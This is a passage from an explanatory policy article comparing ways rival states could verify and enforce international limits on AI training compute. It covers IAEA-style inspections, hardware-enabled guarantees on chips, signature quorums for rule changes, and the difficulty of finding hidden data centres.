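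### Did the split protect the inspectors?

The agency's findings have sometimes proved sounder than the decisions of the states that could act on them. On 7 March 2003 its director general told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own searches later found no such programme. The agency had less reason to slant its report because it did not have to justify an invasion.

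But a government under investigation may not care that the inspectors and the enforcers are separate. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack, and in July Iran suspended cooperation. The agency lost access because of what others did after its report, although it had ordered nothing itself.

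The main drawback for enforcement was delay. The first sanctions came 322 days after Iran's referral, long enough for the film studio's cluster to complete almost nine training runs at the European threshold. A controller can also end the monitoring. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN panel of experts that had tracked violations of the sanctions on North Korea.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran kept permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their vetoes to block the return of sanctions. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that wanted enforcement could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that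 snapback still depends on governments to carry out the decision.

*Toward a Global Regime* calls the nuclear system the most successful model available, despite its failure over North Korea. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse give two reasons why it would work badly for chips. Uranium enriched for a bomb differs physically from uranium enriched for a power station, whereas a computation leaves no trace on the chip that performed it. Nuclear inspectors can also plan their visits by estimating how quickly a state could make enough material for a bomb, but nobody can predict AI progress well enough to plan inspections that way.

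### An agreed referee beside every chip

If states cannot find an inspector they all trust, they might build a substitute. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such guarantees, or flexHEG, for this purpose.

An AI chip and a small secure processor would sit together in a sealed enclosure. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through the processor, which could check it against agreed rules and block anything that broke them. The processor would therefore do both the watching and the stopping, without first sending a message to an agency.

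Suppose the rule is that nobody may train a model with more than 10^25 operations. Thousands of chips share the work of a large training run and constantly exchange intermediate results. Each chip's secure processor would attach a signed receipt to every result, recording how much computation had gone into it. The next chip's processor would add that chip's work to the total and pass on a new receipt. If combining two results would push the total past 10^25, the processor would block the chip from combining them.

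The receipts could also stay within the system. A group of processors could reduce them to one signed claim that the model took fewer than 10^25 operations, without disclosing the exact figure, the data or the design. If the processors enforced the limit themselves, the owner would not need to report even that claim. Petrie and colleagues want no device to "phone home" without its owner's permission. Devices would receive rule changes without having to send anything back, and an owner could carry the changes by hand to a data centre with no internet connection.

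Blocking is optional, since the processor could merely certify compliance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* justifies blocking on the grounds that the threat of punishment may not deter terrorists who are indifferent to it or states powerful enough to resist it.

### Who may change the rules?

The processor would accept a new rule only if enough named parties had signed it. These could be governments, or their representatives at a body like the IAEA. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that different kinds of update could need different signatories, so a security repair might require fewer signatures than a new limit on training. An update could also change who must sign the next one, so the list of signatories would be the most valuable thing to gain control of.

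Requiring a set number of signatures does not protect every state when some signatories are allies. If five states hold keys and three belong to one alliance, a three-of-five rule lets that alliance restrict the other two without their consent. A four-of-five rule prevents this, but it also lets either side block any change.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip should stop unless it regularly receives an update or a fresh licence, for example every three months, because owners could otherwise avoid a new rule by never installing it. A bloc that refused to sign anything for three months could then halt everyone's chips, including its own, rather than just keep the old rules in force. Under the permanent permission for small clusters, described earlier, a hospital could still keep its model running, but nobody could train a very large one.

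### What each side could inspect

The whole design would be public, but a rival would still want to know why each part was there. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards. They recommend that states design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to each other.

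Rivals who could not manage that might each supply their own processor. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This would prevent either side from using a secret flaw in its own processor to let forbidden work through, but it would also let either side stop the chip by making its processor disagree. Petrie and colleagues consider using three processors and following the majority, which would solve this problem if someone both sides trust supplied the third.

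Each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a strong reason to make the enclosures hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs build each other's processors, because the bloc that built a processor could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict the other's chips.

Factories would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie suggest an inspector from each major bloc on site, cameras, and thorough testing of about one finished device in every thousand. If the tests recognise every sabotaged device, the chance of catching a plot depends on its size:

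| Sabotaged devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 8,000 (the film studio's cluster) | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

This suits a limit on training, because cheating on a large run takes thousands of devices. It offers almost no protection against theft of a finished model, because one compromised device may be enough to steal it.

Much of this does not exist. Petrie and colleagues reported work on a demonstration unit costing less than $5,000 and not meant to meet all the security requirements. Companies already sell sealed enclosures for small cryptographic processors, but AI chips produce far more heat. Nobody has shown publicly whether a state could break into the best enclosures, or at what cost per chip. Encrypting all the traffic between chips could take about 3% of an H100's computing power. Designers also need a safe way to recover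 from a faulty update.

Specialists disagree about whether rival states could ever rely on such hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Which tasks survive a falling threshold?

Even perfect hardware gives no information about chips that lack it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement of an international agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They also ask what happens to each task as better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

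They expect monitoring known chips to stay workable, though it would cost more as more sites became capable of a violation. If the chips are in a few registered buildings, inspectors can watch them continuously, and the operator can cut the power as a last resort. Tracking new chips also looks workable because the supply chain is concentrated, with one Dutch company, ASML, making the most advanced chip-printing machines. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

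Hidden chips are the weak point of shared monitoring. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Satellites can pick out a data centre of about 10 megawatts by its cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every site above that size but none of the four below it.

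The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's findings and how long each site would take to reach two proposed limits on training if its chips worked as fast as the film studio's. *Toward a Global Regime* would set the limit at 10^25 operations, and a 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at 10^24.

| Hidden site, in H100 chips or their equivalent | What could give it away | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^24 |
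|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very difficult to conceal | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant visible from space, unless someone disguises it | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hotels and hospitals | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 100 | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 9.5 months |

If the limit is ten times lower, a site a tenth of the size can exceed it in the same 29 days, and satellites can't reliably find a site that small. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a determined state might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from one piece of open research, so intelligence agencies may do better, especially with informers.

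Cutting the power at a monitored site is technically reliable, but Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence about known chips also depends on somebody being willing to do it. They leave out sovereignty and acknowledge that they have not considered how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A government that had just expelled the inspectors would be very unlikely to let its operator cut the power.

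### How the proposals assign the roles

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include on-site inspectors, but only four include kill switches. Few specify who would decide between watching and stopping.

*Toward a Global Regime*, which Koopmanschap also helped write, goes further than most proposals. An international body would set the limit on training and approve the hardware. Chips would stop automatically at the limit, national customs and export agencies would deal with smuggling, and inspectors would audit the results. The proposal is less definite about who would issue licences, which could be a national regulator or a treaty body. The choice matters because a national regulator could keep renewing licences for its own country's secret project, while a treaty body could stop chips inside a state that objected.

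*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what governments would need for a worldwide halt. Like Ansari, it rates inspections as much closer to ready than controls built into chips. It mostly assigns the work to unnamed "authorities". One of its plans partly avoids the problem by halting the production of new AI chips. Chip factories are few, huge and fragile, so each rival could check for itself that the other's factories had stopped. Halting production would not affect chips already in use.

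| Proposal | Who detects | Who judges | Who stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward a Global Regime* | Inspectors, chip registers and cloud companies | An international body sets limits; a national or treaty body decides on licences | The chips, backed by national agencies |
| Barnett and colleagues | Inspectors, cameras, whistleblowers and spies | "Authorities" | "Authorities", at data centres or chip factories |
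| Koopmanschap and Barten | Inspectors at known sites; many methods for hidden ones | Left to later research | The site's operator, in the last resort |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board (one option) | Cloud companies check that a developer has given notice of a large run | The host government or an international body receives the notice | The cloud company refuses compute if there was no notice |
| flexHEG with enforcement switched on | The secure processor | A quorum of states sets the rules; the processor applies them | The secure processor |

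### Three designs and their weak points

States could copy the nuclear system, with neutral inspectors who report and national governments that enforce. This arrangement could begin soonest, though Ansari notes that inspection takes many people and cannot be continuous. However, the government most likely to be cheating would keep the power to stop the activity, as North Korea's did. Defenders can answer that expelling inspectors would itself alert the other states, which can agree on the consequences beforehand. A snapback rule could cut off the offender's supply of new chips within days unless a majority voted otherwise. That would hurt a state planning years of AI development, but it would not interrupt a run already under way.

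Processors that enforce agreed rules automatically would interrupt a prohibited computation, and a state could not prevent this by negotiating. But a faulty rule or hidden flaw could disable chips in every country at once, and millions of existing chips have no such processor. Supporters would reply that states can start by using the processors only to issue signed claims, then turn on blocking after years of testing, while keeping older chips in a few monitored buildings. This is sensible, but until blocking is turned on, governments would still have to stop prohibited computations themselves.

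A third possibility is to hold the keys jointly. Several governments might have to sign before a very large run could begin, or before anyone could decrypt and use the finished model. They could also put the most sensitive work in the neutral data centres that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, which rival states would build and guard together. But a government could withhold its signature to win a concession on trade or territory. States could limit the damage by requiring joint keys only for new runs above a high limit, so that a deadlock would delay the next model without interrupting existing services. A country that was behind in AI would still have a lasting reason to refuse, unless the agreement gave it a share of the benefits. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest subsidised access to the leading models for states that agree not to build their own.

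None of these designs can stop chips that nobody has found, so each would need national intelligence services to keep looking for them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls to test checks that a later AI agreement could adopt, though these checks only detect violations. China would also have little reason to trust equipment that the United States had first developed to keep chips away from it.

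Rivals that reject all three would still watch and stop each other as best they could. Barnett and colleagues also assess *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. Each state would then be able both to watch its rival and to stop it. Each would gather evidence in secret, judge it alone and act without warning, and a state attacked because of a false alarm might retaliate.
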